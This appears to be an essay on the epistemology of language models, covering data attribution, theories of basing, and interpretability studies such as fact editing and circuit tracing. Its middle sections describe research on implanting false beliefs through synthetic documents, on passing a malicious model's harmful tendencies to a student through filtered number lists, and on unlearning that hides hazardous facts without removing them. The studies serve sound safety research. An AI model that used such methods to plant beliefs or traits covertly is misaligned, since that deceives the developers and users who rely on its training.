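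Most respondents thought that non-human entities can know things. When asked whether language models have knowledge now, 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% said yes, while 31% of the computer scientists said no and 34% said yes. More people thought that models could have knowledge in theory, including 24% of the philosophers and 55% of the computer scientists. Among the philosophers, 33% favoured a separate definition of knowledge for non-humans, as did 44% of the computer scientists.

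Fierro and colleagues illustrated the definitions by asking the model Llama-3 about platypuses. It said that platypuses are mammals and lay eggs, but also that mammals don't lay eggs. By the first definition, it doesn't know that platypuses are mammals, because its beliefs conflict. When asked for a step-by-step explanation, it correctly listed the features that platypuses share with other mammals, and they concluded that it did know this by the second definition.

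That conclusion is too generous if justification depends on what the original answer was based on. The explanation shows that the model can make a good case for the claim when asked. This might satisfy Leite, if the model were committed to the reasons it gave, but it doesn't show that those reasons had anything to do with the original answer.

The survey is too small to support precise comparisons. About 50 philosophers took part, so the 11% who said models have knowledge were five or six people. Fierro and colleagues recruited volunteers through mailing lists and personal contacts, so the respondents may not be typical of either profession. They also acknowledge that the word "useful" may have misled people about the prediction definition, and that they shortened the first definition by leaving out the requirement to believe everything that follows.

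Some of the definitions are also questionable versions of the philosophers' views. The survey takes justified true belief from Robert Nozick, who is better known for the theory that knowledge is belief that tracks the truth. The idea of a "knowledge bank" differs greatly from Williamson's view that knowledge is basic, so the 84% who rejected that idea weren't necessarily rejecting Williamson's view. Because "now" meant 2024, some of those who said no may have been judging the mistakes of models that developers have since replaced, though others would say no to any model that lacked a mind.

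Members of the public may not have settled views about language models. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), some participants watched three videos about the models, totaling less than five minutes, before rating the models' mental capacities. Others relied only on their previous experience. Presenting the models as companions affected the ratings. Participants rated mental capacities rather than justification, but anyone who surveys the public on whether a model's beliefs are justified will have to be careful about how they introduce the model.

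## Tracing beliefs to training data: mathematical analysis and training experiments

Alvin Goldman argues against internalism with the example of Sally, who believes that broccoli is healthy but has forgotten where she read it. In one version her source was the science section of the *New York Times*, and in the other it was the *National Enquirer*, which Goldman assumes to be unreliable. He thinks her belief is justified only in the first version, though she can no longer tell which one she read. A trained network seems to be in the same position on nearly every topic.

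### Good and bad sources, both forgotten

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Memory* sets out the reliabilist solution. Remembering takes an earlier belief as input and produces the same belief later. Reliabilists require only that this process produce mostly true beliefs when it starts from true ones. If it does, the later belief is justified provided that the earlier one was. Alexander Jackson summarizes this as "garbage in, garbage out". Sally's *Times* belief is therefore justified, but her *Enquirer* belief is not.

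Feldman and Conee answer that Sally is justified either way. Besides the feel of her recollection, she has background evidence that she could easily recall: people often say that vegetables are healthy, and her memory is usually right about such things. She had a reason to distrust the tabloid when she read it, but she lost that reason when she forgot the source. They agree with Goldman that the tabloid reader doesn't know that broccoli is healthy, but they think she lacks knowledge only because her reasonable belief is true by luck. They also imagine that Sally learned about peas from the *Times* and about broccoli from the *Enquirer*, and has forgotten both sources. They argue that it would be completely unreasonable for her to give up one belief and keep the other.

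An internalist can also side with Goldman about the tabloid. Barnett, in *Internalism, Stored Beliefs, and Forgotten Evidence*, describes a form of internalism on which past mental states count as well as present ones. Last year Maria came to believe, for bad reasons she has since forgotten, that Dean Martin was Italian. If we ask only what she should do today, keeping the belief looks best, because she has no reason to drop it. Barnett tentatively replies that we should assess her options over the whole period. On this view, her best option was to withhold belief last year and keep withholding it now, so having no reason to change her mind today isn't enough to justify her belief.

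Many reliabilists and some internalists agree that memory can preserve justification. *Preservationism in the Epistemology of Memory* (Frise, 2017) describes preservationism as the view that if someone formed a justified belief and has retained it in memory, the belief is still justified unless they have a reason against it. So preservationism can show that a network's belief is justified only if the network once held that belief with justification.

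Unlike Sally, who had a reason and lost it, the network probably never had one, at least in pre-training. Pre-training taught it to predict a guidebook's words, which didn't require it to accept them or conclude anything from them. The network did have the page in front of it, but only in the limited sense that its activations briefly represented the page.

Developers could match Sally's case more closely by showing a trained model the guidebook page, letting it conclude that Koraku-en is in Okayama, and then training it to give the same answer without the page. That model would once have drawn its conclusion from a premise. So a single network could have forgotten its evidence for some beliefs and never have had any evidence for others.

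If the network never had a reason, a reliabilist can treat training as the process that formed the belief, rather than one that preserved it, and ask how often that process produces true beliefs. Feldman and Conee would look for something that supports the belief now, such as the model's information that it is usually right about famous places. Barnett's internalist has the most difficulty, because it is doubtful that a half-trained network had any perspective from which it could have responded well or badly to the guidebook.

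Frise, who rejects preservationism, raises two problems that apply to networks. In the first, Smith has a justified belief whose evidence he has forgotten, and an exact mental twin of Smith suddenly comes into existence. The twin has no past, so preservation can't justify his belief. If the belief isn't justified, two people who are mentally alike differ in justification, and preservationism has much the same problem as reliabilism has with the demon's victim. If it is justified, something other than preservation must explain why, and perhaps that explains Smith's justification too. The network equivalent would be a file of random numbers that happened to match the weights of a trained model.

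In Frise's second problem, Brown learned something from a textbook called *United States History* but has forgotten where she learned it. She then discovers that the textbook is mostly false. If she remembered her source, this discovery would give her a reason to doubt the belief. Preservationists have to decide whether it gives her a reason even though she has forgotten, and Frise argues that either answer creates a problem for their view.

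A language model could easily be in Brown's position. Suppose a publisher withdraws a guidebook because its author invented half the entries, and a user tells the model. The model might agree that nobody should trust the guidebook and still have no way of telling which of its answers came from there. Developers who have the training data can at least try to trace those answers.

### What a small network keeps

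A network with two weights shows what training keeps and what it discards. The network multiplies the first input number by the first weight and the second by the second weight, then adds the results. A positive output means "Okayama" and a negative one means "Osaka". Both weights start at zero, and there are three training texts, each reduced to two numbers:

| Text | Input | Target |
|---|---|---|
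| A | (1, 0) | 1 |
| B | (1, 1) | 1 |
| C | (0, 1) | -1 |

Texts A and B favour Okayama, and C favours Osaka. The error on each text is half the squared difference between the network's output and the target. To reduce the total error, a training step of size 0.5 changes the weights by 0.5 × (target − output) × input for each text. Every output is 0 at the start, so A changes the weights by (0.5, 0), B by (0.5, 0.5) and C by (0, -0.5). The new weights are the sum of these changes, (1, 0).

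Given the input (1, 1), the network outputs 1 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 1, which means "Okayama". We can divide this output among the texts by multiplying each text's change to the weights by the same input. A contributed 0.5, B 1.0 and C -0.5.

Nobody could work out these shares from the weights alone, because a single text with input (2, 0) and target 1 would also have produced the weights (1, 0). The two networks would give identical answers to every question, although one learned from three texts that disagreed and the other from a single text that nothing contradicted. The weights reflect the overall effect of the evidence, but they don't show what the evidence was or whether some of it pointed the other way. Something similar happens when a person forgets a reason for doubt.

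A real network has billions of weights and can store far more about its training text, including some passages word for word. So the example shows only that weights can answer a question without recording where the answer came from.

A second training step makes it harder even to say what each text did. After the first step the network gets A and B exactly right, so only C changes the weights, to (1, -0.5), and the answer falls to 0.5. If we remove some of the texts and repeat both steps from the beginning, we get the following:

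| Texts removed | Final weights | Answer to (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, -0.5) | 0.5 |
| A | (0.75, -0.25) | 0.5 |
| B | (0.75, -0.75) | 0 |
| C | (0.75, 0.25) | 1 |
| A and B | (0, -0.75) | -0.75 |

Removing A makes no difference to the answer, although A contributed 0.5 to it in the first step. Without A, the network still has something to learn from B in the second step, and this exactly makes up for the loss. Removing B lowers the answer by 0.5. But removing both lowers it by 1.25 and turns "Okayama" into "Osaka", so we can't find the effect of removing both by adding the effects of removing each.

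This also makes it awkward to compare a network's memory to a storehouse. In the two-weight network, text C changed a weight that B had also changed, so B left no separate record that could have stayed as it was. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Memory*, psychologists have largely given up the storehouse picture of human memory too, because people alter and add to information when they store and recall it. Preservationism then needs revising, since a belief that memory keeps changing may not remain the same belief.

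### Estimating the effect of a training text

Data attribution is the attempt to trace a model's output back to its training examples. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) gives the standard that most methods aim for, which is how much the output would change if the model were retrained without a given example. Nobody can retrain a large model once for every document in its training data, so researchers estimate the change.

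The usual tool is the influence function, which statisticians developed long before deep learning. To estimate the effect of removing a text, we imagine counting it slightly more or less heavily in training and calculate how fast the output would change. We then assume the output would keep changing at that rate until the text counted for nothing. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought the method to modern machine learning in 2017.

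The two-weight network shows how this can go wrong. If text A counts *a* times as much as usual, the answer after two steps is 0.5 + 0.25*a* − 0.25*a*². At *a* = 1 the answer falls at a rate of 0.25 per unit of *a*, so the influence function predicts that removing A would raise the answer from 0.5 to 0.75. In fact the answer stays at 0.5, because it doesn't change linearly with *a*. We get three different figures for text A, each correct for what it measures: 0.5 for the sum of the changes it made, −0.25 for its influence, and 0 for the effect of removing it.

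Researchers usually test attribution methods with the linear datamodeling score, which *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains. They train many models on random subsets of the data and add up the method's scores for the examples in each subset. Then they check whether these totals rank the models in the same order as the models' actual outputs do. A score of 1 means the two rankings match exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated. Adding up the scores assumes that the examples don't interact, and *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) notes that methods usually make this assumption when they estimate the influence of a group of examples.

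For large networks, the estimates were poor until recently, partly because researchers could only approximate the influence function. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) calculated it exactly by working backwards through every step of training. They tested the method by repeatedly removing a random 1% of the training examples and predicting how well the retrained model would do on test examples. The correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.96 for a small image classifier, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model they trained on instructions and responses, it was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing.

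Their method also suits our purposes better than earlier ones, because we want to know what a particular model's belief rests on, just as we might ask why Sally believes something rather than why people like her usually do. Training involves chance, such as the random starting weights and the order of the examples, so the same data can produce different models. Earlier methods predicted what would happen on average if someone trained a new model without a certain text. Ilyas and Engstrom held the random choices fixed and predicted how one particular model would have turned out without it.

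The tests don't settle the case of Koraku-en, though. Removing a random 1% of the data would normally leave about 99% of the texts that mention the garden, but we want to know what would happen without any of them. That is a much larger change for this one belief, and the example with A and B shows why the effects of small changes don't always predict the effects of large ones. The method also requires training to be "smooth", meaning that small changes in how much each example counts don't cause erratic changes in the result. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth and would need adjusting.

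Even a perfect estimate of influence would not show that a text supports the answer. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) distinguishes tests that compare an attribution method with retrained models from tests of whether it ranks known supporting documents first. A method that predicts retrained models well may still fail to find the supporting documents, partly because of randomness in training. Redundant documents and distractors also lower performance. Redundancy is a serious problem for famous facts, because if a thousand pages give Koraku-en's location, removing any one of them may change nothing.

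In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2025) found that the text that moves a language model towards an answer is often not the text that someone would cite for it. They searched a model's pre-training text for passages behind its factual answers. An old method that matches words was better at finding passages that stated the fact, while their own influence-based method was better at finding passages that raised the probability of the right answer when they trained the model on them a little more.

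*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* takes an answer the model has given and, without removing any training examples, trains one copy of the model to make that answer more likely and another to make it less likely. It then ranks training examples by how differently the two copies predict them. The ranking can suggest which texts are related to the answer, but it uses the size of the difference and not its direction, so a text that contradicts the answer might rank as high as one that supports it.

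### Which causes are grounds

Suppose an attribution method worked perfectly and showed that the model outputs "Okayama" because of 40 accurate guidebooks. Whether the model's belief is then based on those guidebooks depends on what it means for a belief to be based on something.

On the most common view, a belief is based on a reason if the reason causes it in an appropriate way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* describes a version by Paul Moser, on which the reason has to sustain the belief, as a rope holds up a hanging plant. The guidebooks don't sustain the model's belief, because the model would give the same answer if every copy of them were destroyed. Other philosophers say the reason only has to have produced the belief originally. Most people can't remember how they learned that tigers are native to Asia, but they still seem justified in believing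 it. On this version, the network's belief could much more easily count as based on a reason, provided that a text can be the network's reason at all.

That proviso matters because philosophers usually take reasons to be states of the believer, not books. The best candidate for such a state is the activations that represented a guidebook page during training. They might count as a reason even if they weren't a belief, because causal theories don't have to restrict reasons to propositions. Korcz's *Recent Work On The Basing Relation* notes that Moser defined basing separately for nonpropositional reasons such as sensations.

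Causal theories also have to rule out causes of the wrong kind. In an example by Alvin Plantinga, someone suddenly sees Sylvia, is so rattled that they drop their tea, and comes to believe that their leg hurts. Their belief that they see Sylvia helped to cause their belief about the leg, but it isn't their reason for it. Philosophers have proposed several repairs, which give different results for networks:

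- Kevin McCain counts only direct causes. The weights come between the guidebooks and the answer, so the guidebooks can't be its basis. Only something that occurs while the network is answering could be.
- John Turri requires that the reason cause the belief through one of the believer's cognitive traits, such as a habit of taking experience at face value. A network that has just started training has no such habits. Later in training it may have some, so a guidebook that it processed late might qualify where an early one didn't.
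- Ru Ye requires the believer to think that the reason supports the belief, and this thought has to be what makes the reason effective. Nothing in the standard training procedure depends on whether the network thinks a text is good evidence.

Marshall Swain's counterfactual theory is broader, because it also counts a reason as a basis for a belief if it would have caused the belief had the actual cause been absent. Swain wanted to handle a case by Keith Lehrer, in which a superstitious lawyer believes, because of a card reading, that his client is innocent of a murder. The lawyer then finds a complicated argument that proves it. He understands the argument, but only his faith in the cards is strong enough to overcome his wish to believe that the police have caught the killer. Lehrer thought that the argument could still give the lawyer knowledge. Swain agreed that the belief is based on the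 argument, because the argument would have produced it if the cards and the emotional obstacle had both been absent.

Training often produces the situation Swain describes. Once a network predicts a text perfectly, that text no longer changes the weights, as with A and B in the second step. A guidebook that arrives after the network has learned where the garden is might therefore have no effect, though the network would have learned the same thing from it if the earlier texts had been missing. A causal theory excludes the late guidebook from the belief's basis, while Swain's might include it. The difference could matter if the early texts were unreliable and the late ones were sound.

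But Swain's theory seems to count some beliefs as based on others when they aren't. Joseph Tolliver imagined a student who measures a pendulum's length and calculates from it how long a swing takes. Her belief about the swing is based on her belief about the length. Yet if she hadn't measured the length, she could have worked it out from the time of the swing, so Swain's theory seems to imply that each belief is based on the other. A language model has many such pairs of beliefs. It can infer the location of the castle near Koraku-en from Koraku-en's location, or Koraku-en's from the castle's, whichever it learned first.

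Doxastic theories say that a belief is based on a reason if the believer thinks that the reason is a good one. A language model might well accept that guidebooks are good evidence of where gardens are, but it would be odd to say that this makes guidebooks the basis of an answer it learned from song lyrics. The standard counterexample is similar. Ezekiel believes whatever his cult leader says, and the leader tells him that his belief in God is a good reason for everything else he believes. Accepting this doesn't make his belief in God the basis of his belief that grass is green. Korcz's own theory allows either causes or beliefs that a reason is good to establish basing, with conditions that exclude Ezekiel's case. But it doesn't allow a belief to be based on a reason that the believer no longer has, so it also excludes the training text as a basis.

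Moore (2023), in *Can the Epistemic Basing Relation be a Brain Process?*, argues that no belief can be based on brain processing as such. Reasons are beliefs that stand in logical relations to a conclusion, and the electrical and chemical signals that neurons exchange don't stand in logical relations. People can also identify their reasons by reflection and change them by deliberating, but they can't do this with the firing of their neurons. Moore adds that reliability wouldn't make a belief properly based. Even if tarot cards were somehow always accurate, a belief that came from them would lack a proper basis, because the cards have no logical connection to the belief.

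The argument applies to weights. In the two-weight network, 0.5 + 1.0 − 0.5 = 1 explains the answer completely, and none of these numbers is a premise. But Moore allows that a reason may be realised in a brain process, as long as the reason causes the belief because it is a good one and not because of its physical properties. When a model answers from a guidebook page in its prompt, its activations might realise a reason in this way. When the prompt contains only the question, whether they do would depend on how the network retrieves stored facts.

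Moore also limits the argument to beliefs based on other beliefs and allows that externalists may accept other kinds of basing. So the argument doesn't show that a network's stored beliefs are unjustified, any more than it shows this about people, whose beliefs also depend on processes they can't detect. Moore's treatment of forgotten reasons does raise a problem for networks. He says a person's unconscious reasons can count because the person once thought them through or could bring them to mind. A network that learned a fact in pre-training may never have thought through its reasons and may be unable to bring them to mind.

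### False facts from synthetic documents

Attribution methods estimate what would have happened with different training data. Researchers can also test this directly by changing the data. In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) did this with false claims. For each claim, they described an imaginary world in which it was true and had a language model write many varied documents set in that world, such as news articles and textbook passages. They then trained a model on the documents as in pre-training, so the training included no question-answering practice. Afterwards the model usually behaved as though it believed the claim, unless the claim was extremely implausible.

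A model could do this superficially, by repeating a phrase it has seen thousands of times. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Believe It or Not* by checking whether models used an implanted fact in related tasks, including estimates several steps removed from it. They also checked whether models stuck to the fact when they reasoned for longer or were challenged, and whether the activations resembled those for facts learned in the ordinary way. Models trained on synthetic documents often passed these tests. Stating the false fact in a prompt, or editing the weights directly, did not implant it as deeply. However, implanted beliefs that contradicted basic knowledge of the world gave way more easily and looked different in the activations.

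These experiments provide better evidence of causation than any estimate of influence, because the researchers added the documents themselves and could compare the model before and after. They also show how little a network's present state reveals about the quality of its sources. If an implanted falsehood and an ordinary fact hold up equally well under questioning and have similar internal representations, the model is in the same position as Sally with her peas and her broccoli. Feldman and Conee's reasoning suggests that the model is equally justified in both beliefs, if it is justified in either. Goldman's suggests that the implanted belief is permanently unjustified because it came from fabricated documents.

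The thousands of documents that agreed on the false claim provided little independent evidence for it, because they all came from one invented description. A careful reader who noticed this would discount them heavily. The training procedure doesn't, because each document changes the network's weights according to how badly the network predicts it, regardless of who wrote it.

The resistance of basic knowledge looks more like reasoning, because people who read that gravity works differently from how physicists say it does will also compare the claim with everything else they know. But the network may have seen so much more text that fits ordinary physics that the new documents couldn't outweigh it. In the two-weight network, text C counteracted A and B without anything recognising a contradiction. Slocum and colleagues' results fit both explanations. They do show that the effect of a text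 depends on what the network has already learned, so a belief's causes include much more than the documents that mention it.

### Traits carried by lists of numbers

Training text can also change a model's answers without containing anything relevant to them. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a language model to love owls and then had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any reply that contained anything but numbers in the required format, then trained a fresh copy of the original model, the "student", on 10,000 of the remaining examples. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Number lists from a model without the instruction had no such effect.

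The same thing happened with more worrying traits. The researchers took a model that had become generally malicious after being trained to write insecure code, and had it generate lists of numbers. They removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. A student trained on the rest gave harmful answers to neutral questions nearly 10% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model and less than 1% for students trained on ordinary models' lists.

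Two results count against the idea that the numbers contain a hidden code for owls. The effect mostly disappeared when the student and the model that wrote the lists had different starting points, though other models should be able to read a meaningful code too. And when the researchers put the lists in a model's prompt instead of training on them, the model didn't pick up the trait.

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. Suppose a teacher and a student start with the same weights, and the teacher takes a small training step. If the student then takes a small enough step towards matching the teacher's outputs, on any inputs, it can't move away from what the teacher learned. In the two-weight network, for example, suppose a teacher starts at (0, 0) and learns the weights (1, 0), so its output always equals the first input number. A student that also starts at (0, 0)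 copies the teacher's output on a single input. A step of size 0.5 changes the student's first weight by half the square of that input's first number. This can't be negative, so the first weight never moves in the wrong direction. In this network the student would also move towards the teacher from other starting points, but in a deep network the shared start matters, because the same weight can have quite different effects in two networks that started differently.

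Another of their experiments comes closer to a belief than loving owls does. They trained a small teacher network to recognise handwritten digits. Besides its ten outputs for the digits, it had a few meaningless extra outputs that were not used in its training. A student with the same starting weights then learned to copy only the extra outputs, on images of random noise. Although the student had never trained on a digit or a digit's label, it classified more than half of a set of real digits correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing.

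If the student's answers count as beliefs, a reliabilist can give the student some credit, because the answers are accurate more often than chance and that accuracy comes from a teacher that learned from real digits. A pupil who learns from a good teacher gets similar credit, but the pupil hears claims and can accept them. The student network was trained on the teacher's numerical outputs, which were not claims about digits, for images that showed nothing. An ideal attribution method would correctly identify those outputs as the cause of the student's answers, but they are not its grounds for those answers.

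The noise images are a harder case for causal theories of basing than the spilled tea. In the tea case, the chain of causes runs outside the person's thinking, so a theory can exclude it by requiring every link to be a reason, a belief or an inference. That rule would exclude the noise images, but it would also exclude the guidebooks, because the student learned from the noise by the same kind of weight adjustment that teaches a language model where Koraku-en is. To count the guidebooks as a basis for the model's belief and exclude the noise, a causal theorist has to claim that the guidebooks changed the weights because of their content.

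Researchers could test this in two ways. If the model learned from what a guidebook says, it should learn much the same thing from a paraphrase or translation, and a network with different starting weights should learn much the same thing from the original text. The number lists largely failed the second test. The synthetic documents about false facts would probably pass both, since their wording varied and the method worked on models of different sizes. Passing would show that a belief came from the content of its sources, as Sally's did in both versions of her story, but it wouldn't identify those sources, such as which newspaper Sally had read.

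## Studies of how networks store and use what they have learned

A model that learned from accurate guidebooks where Koraku-en is no longer has access to them when someone asks. Whatever supports its answer then has to be in its weights and activations, and has to be separate enough from everything else stored there to be the reason for this answer in particular.

We ordinarily assume that people's beliefs are separate in this way. *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (Ramsey, Stich and Garon, 1990) gives the example of Inspector Clouseau, who hears that the butler spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, and he concludes that the butler is lying. Either belief would have been enough, but we assume there is a fact about whether he used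 one, the other or both. If he had good grounds for his belief about the train but merely dreamt that the hotel was closed, whether his conclusion is justified could depend on which belief he used.

### Sixteen propositions in one set of weights

Ramsey and colleagues called this assumption propositional modularity. It is the view that beliefs have meanings, cause other beliefs and actions, and are discrete, so that someone can gain or lose one at a time. For example, Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator.

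They then described a small network that seems to have no discrete beliefs. It judged 16 propositions, such as "Dogs have fur", each coded as a string of 16 ones and zeros. The network had 16 input units, four units in a middle layer and one output unit, and training adjusted the weights until the output was high for true propositions and low for false ones. They trained a second network on the same 16 propositions and a 17th, "Fish have eggs". The weights of the two networks differed throughout, and no group of weights in the second network corresponded to the extra proposition.

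Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If people have beliefs, it makes sense to ask which belief caused a given answer and which ones were idle.
2. In these networks, many weights and all the middle units help to produce every answer.
3. So it makes no sense to ask which stored proposition caused an answer.
4. So if human memory works like these networks, people don't have beliefs.

Ramsey and colleagues defended only this conditional conclusion and took no position on whether human memory works that way. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* objects to the last step by pointing out that quantum physics doesn't vindicate our ordinary picture of tables and chairs, yet nobody infers that there are no tables.

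Step 3 would be a problem for a network's justification even without step 4. If there is no fact about which stored information an answer rests on, there is no fact about whether it rests on good information. One reply is that beliefs are patterns of activation, which differ from question to question. Ramsey and colleagues answered that activations are too brief to be beliefs, since people keep their beliefs while thinking about something else. This objection is weaker if, as Goldstein and Levinstein suggest, a network's beliefs are the occurrent ones it forms during a conversation. Even then, we need to know what in the weights produced them.

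Step 3 also doesn't follow from step 2. Take a two-weight network like the one that learned to answer "Okayama", except that a positive output now means "Paris" and a negative one "Berlin". The input for the Eiffel Tower is (2, 1), the input for the Brandenburg Gate is (1, 2), and the weights are (1, -1). The outputs are 2 − 1 = 1 for the tower and 1 − 2 = −1 for the gate, so both answers are right and both weights contribute to each. Yet we can write the weights as the sum of two parts:

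| | Weights | Output for the tower | Output for the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower part | (2/3, -1/3) | 1 | 0 |
| Gate part | (1/3, -2/3) | 0 | -1 |
| Whole network | (1, -1) | 1 | -1 |

When someone asks about the tower, the part of the weights that stores its location produces the whole answer, and the part that stores the gate's location is inactive. If we subtract the gate part, the network loses the gate's location and nothing else. So stored facts can be discrete even if no single weight belongs to just one of them.

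A defender of Ramsey and colleagues could reply that there are endless ways to split (1, -1) into two parts, and that we chose this one to get the result we wanted. That's partly true, but the choice wasn't arbitrary, because it depends on which inputs the network receives for each landmark. The split also wouldn't keep a third landmark separate if its input were (1, 1). That landmark would use both parts, and no change to the two weights could alter its answer while preserving the answers for the other two. Researchers have to find out by experiment whether a large network keeps its facts apart in this way.

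### Davies's conditions for tacit knowledge

Also in 1990, the philosopher Martin Davies proposed a test for the kind of structure that Ramsey and colleagues thought was missing. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) places it between two ideas of what it is to know a rule. An old-fashioned expert system knows a rule explicitly, because its programmers put a statement such as "Paris is the capital of France" in a database that the system consults. At the other extreme, a system merely conforms to a rule if its behaviour fits the rule. A network that tells cats from dogs may conform to "pointy ears mean cat" and equally to "slitted pupils mean cat", so we can't tell from conformity alone which feature it uses.

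Davies's middle notion is tacit knowledge, and it has three conditions:

- **Semantic description.** The system's inputs and outputs represent something.
- **Causal systematicity.** When several inputs and outputs share a pattern of meaning, one mechanism inside the system is responsible for all of them. Every question about where the Eiffel Tower is, however worded, should go through the same mechanism.
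- **Syntactic structure.** Inputs that are alike in meaning share some physical property, and this property is what engages the mechanism. ("Syntactic" has nothing to do with grammar here.)

A network that had memorised a separate answer to each wording of the question would fail the condition of causal systematicity, even if it never made a mistake. Researchers can distinguish it from a network that uses one mechanism for every wording by altering whatever produces one of the answers. The answers to the other wordings will also change if the mechanism is shared, but not if each answer is stored separately.

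Davies thought networks fail the condition of syntactic structure. A symbolic system uses the same symbol for coffee wherever it occurs, but in a network, "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee" produce somewhat different patterns of activation, and there may be no part that all the coffee patterns share. Without a shared property, nothing guarantees that the same mechanism will handle them all.

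Budding argues that this condition is too strict. Words with similar meanings get similar embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that a language model starts from. Budding proposes that it's enough for inputs with similar meanings to be close together, since closeness can lead the model to process them with the same mechanism, just as an identical property would.

The weaker condition seems reasonable, but meeting it shows less than meeting Davies's would. Questions about Koraku-en in Okayama and Korakuen in Tokyo may well start out close together, even though they need different answers. So closeness can't show that a shared mechanism exists. Evidence for one has to come from tampering with real models, and Budding looks for it there.

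Tacit knowledge in this sense also isn't a kind of justified belief. Budding sets aside whether it deserves the name "knowledge", and notes that speakers may have tacit knowledge of a grammatical rule without the concepts to state it. A model that said the Eiffel Tower was in Rome, however anyone phrased the question, could meet all three conditions. Meeting them would still answer Ramsey and colleagues, because it would mean that something in the network causes one family of answers and not others.

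### Finding a fact and changing it

The experiments Budding relies on come from Kevin Meng and colleagues, who in 2022 tried to find where a language model stores facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. Each layer of the model has two components. The attention component moves information from one word to another, and the other component, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on one word at a time. Meng and colleagues used a method called causal tracing:

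1. Give the model "The Eiffel Tower is located in", and record all its activations as it predicts "Paris".
2. Run it again, but scramble the activations for the tower's name, so that the model no longer predicts "Paris".
3. Repeat the scrambled run many times, each time restoring some of the recorded activations, and note which ones bring "Paris" back.

Much of the difference came from activations in the middle-layer MLPs, especially at the last word of the name. Meng and colleagues concluded that these MLPs work like a lookup table. When the model processes "Tower", the pattern for the Eiffel Tower acts as a key, and the MLPs add a value that represents properties of the tower, such as its location. Over the next layers, attention carries the location to the end of the sentence, where it raises the probability of "Paris".

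If that's right, changing the value should change the fact. Their editing method calculates a small change to one MLP's weights that ties the old key to a new value and changes the values for other keys as little as possible. We can do the same in the two-weight network by subtracting the tower part twice, which gives (-1/3, -1/3). This changes both weights, but the only answer that changes is the tower's location, which is now Berlin. The network still puts the gate in Berlin.

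After a similar edit, the language model behaved as if the Eiffel Tower were in Berlin, and generated text saying that someone walking to it would pass the Brandenburg Gate. Edits usually carried over to rewordings of the sentence and usually left unrelated facts unchanged, though there were exceptions to both patterns. Budding takes this as preliminary evidence of causal systematicity. The Brandenburg Gate example is especially helpful, because a model that had only memorised a new sentence would not be expected to mention the gate.

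But a successful edit doesn't show that the fact was stored where the researchers made the edit. Peter Hase and colleagues repeated the experiments in 2023 and found that edits in other places worked about as well as edits in the places causal tracing had identified. The edit may add a signal that overpowers the old one, which could be spread over several layers. This would also help explain why Slocum and colleagues found that directly edited facts take hold less deeply than facts learned from documents.

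Training a model to forget raises a similar problem. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous facts about cybersecurity. Most of the methods seemed to hide the facts without removing them. A model that no longer answers a question may therefore still contain the information it once used to answer it, so we can't identify all of a network's beliefs from its answers alone.

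### From Dallas to Austin

Researchers have also traced answers that take more than one step. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked the model Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. To follow what happened inside, they replaced the model's MLPs with a substitute built from "features", each of which ideally responds to one recognisable thing. They found the following path to the answer:

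1. The word "Dallas" activated features for Dallas, and these activated features for Texas.
2. The word "capital" activated features that favour naming a capital city.
3. The Texas features and the capital features together activated features that favour the word "Austin".
4. The model answered "Austin".

The researchers then went back to the original model, suppressed the activity for Texas and put in activity for California. The model answered "Sacramento".

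This is the best evidence so far that something inside a network can work as a premise. Moore allows that a brain process may realise a reason if it causes the belief because the reason is a good one. The swap shows that the effect depended on which state the activations represented, and that the model combined the state sensibly with the request for a capital. This doesn't quite establish that Moore's condition is met.

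It also answers Clouseau's question. The model reached Austin both through Texas and by a shortcut directly from Dallas, as one would expect if the two names often occur together in text. On a causal theory of basing, the model's answer was based partly on a good inference and partly on an association, and researchers could measure how much each contributed by blocking the other.

But the substitute copies the original model imperfectly, and Lindsey and colleagues said their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) avoided the substitute by tracing answers through the model's own neurons, the individual units inside its MLPs. On the same kind of question, they found small groups of neurons that mapped a city to its state, and they could change the answer by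 adjusting those neurons.

If asked which of Japan's islands Koraku-en is on, a model might similarly go from the garden to Okayama and from there to Honshu. A researcher who found that path could say what the answer was based on. If the model were asked which city the garden is in, the path would probably end at the lookup, with no earlier step serving as a ground the way Texas does. Tracing can therefore reveal the grounds of an inferred belief without finding any for a recalled one.

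### What single neurons do

Until recently, most researchers thought that a network's neurons were too muddled to interpret. One neuron in Inception v1, an early image network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) cited it as an example of why the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. That would revive the worry of Ramsey and colleagues in a new form, since a neuron's contribution to an answer about cats would be mixed up with information about cars only because the network had too few neurons.

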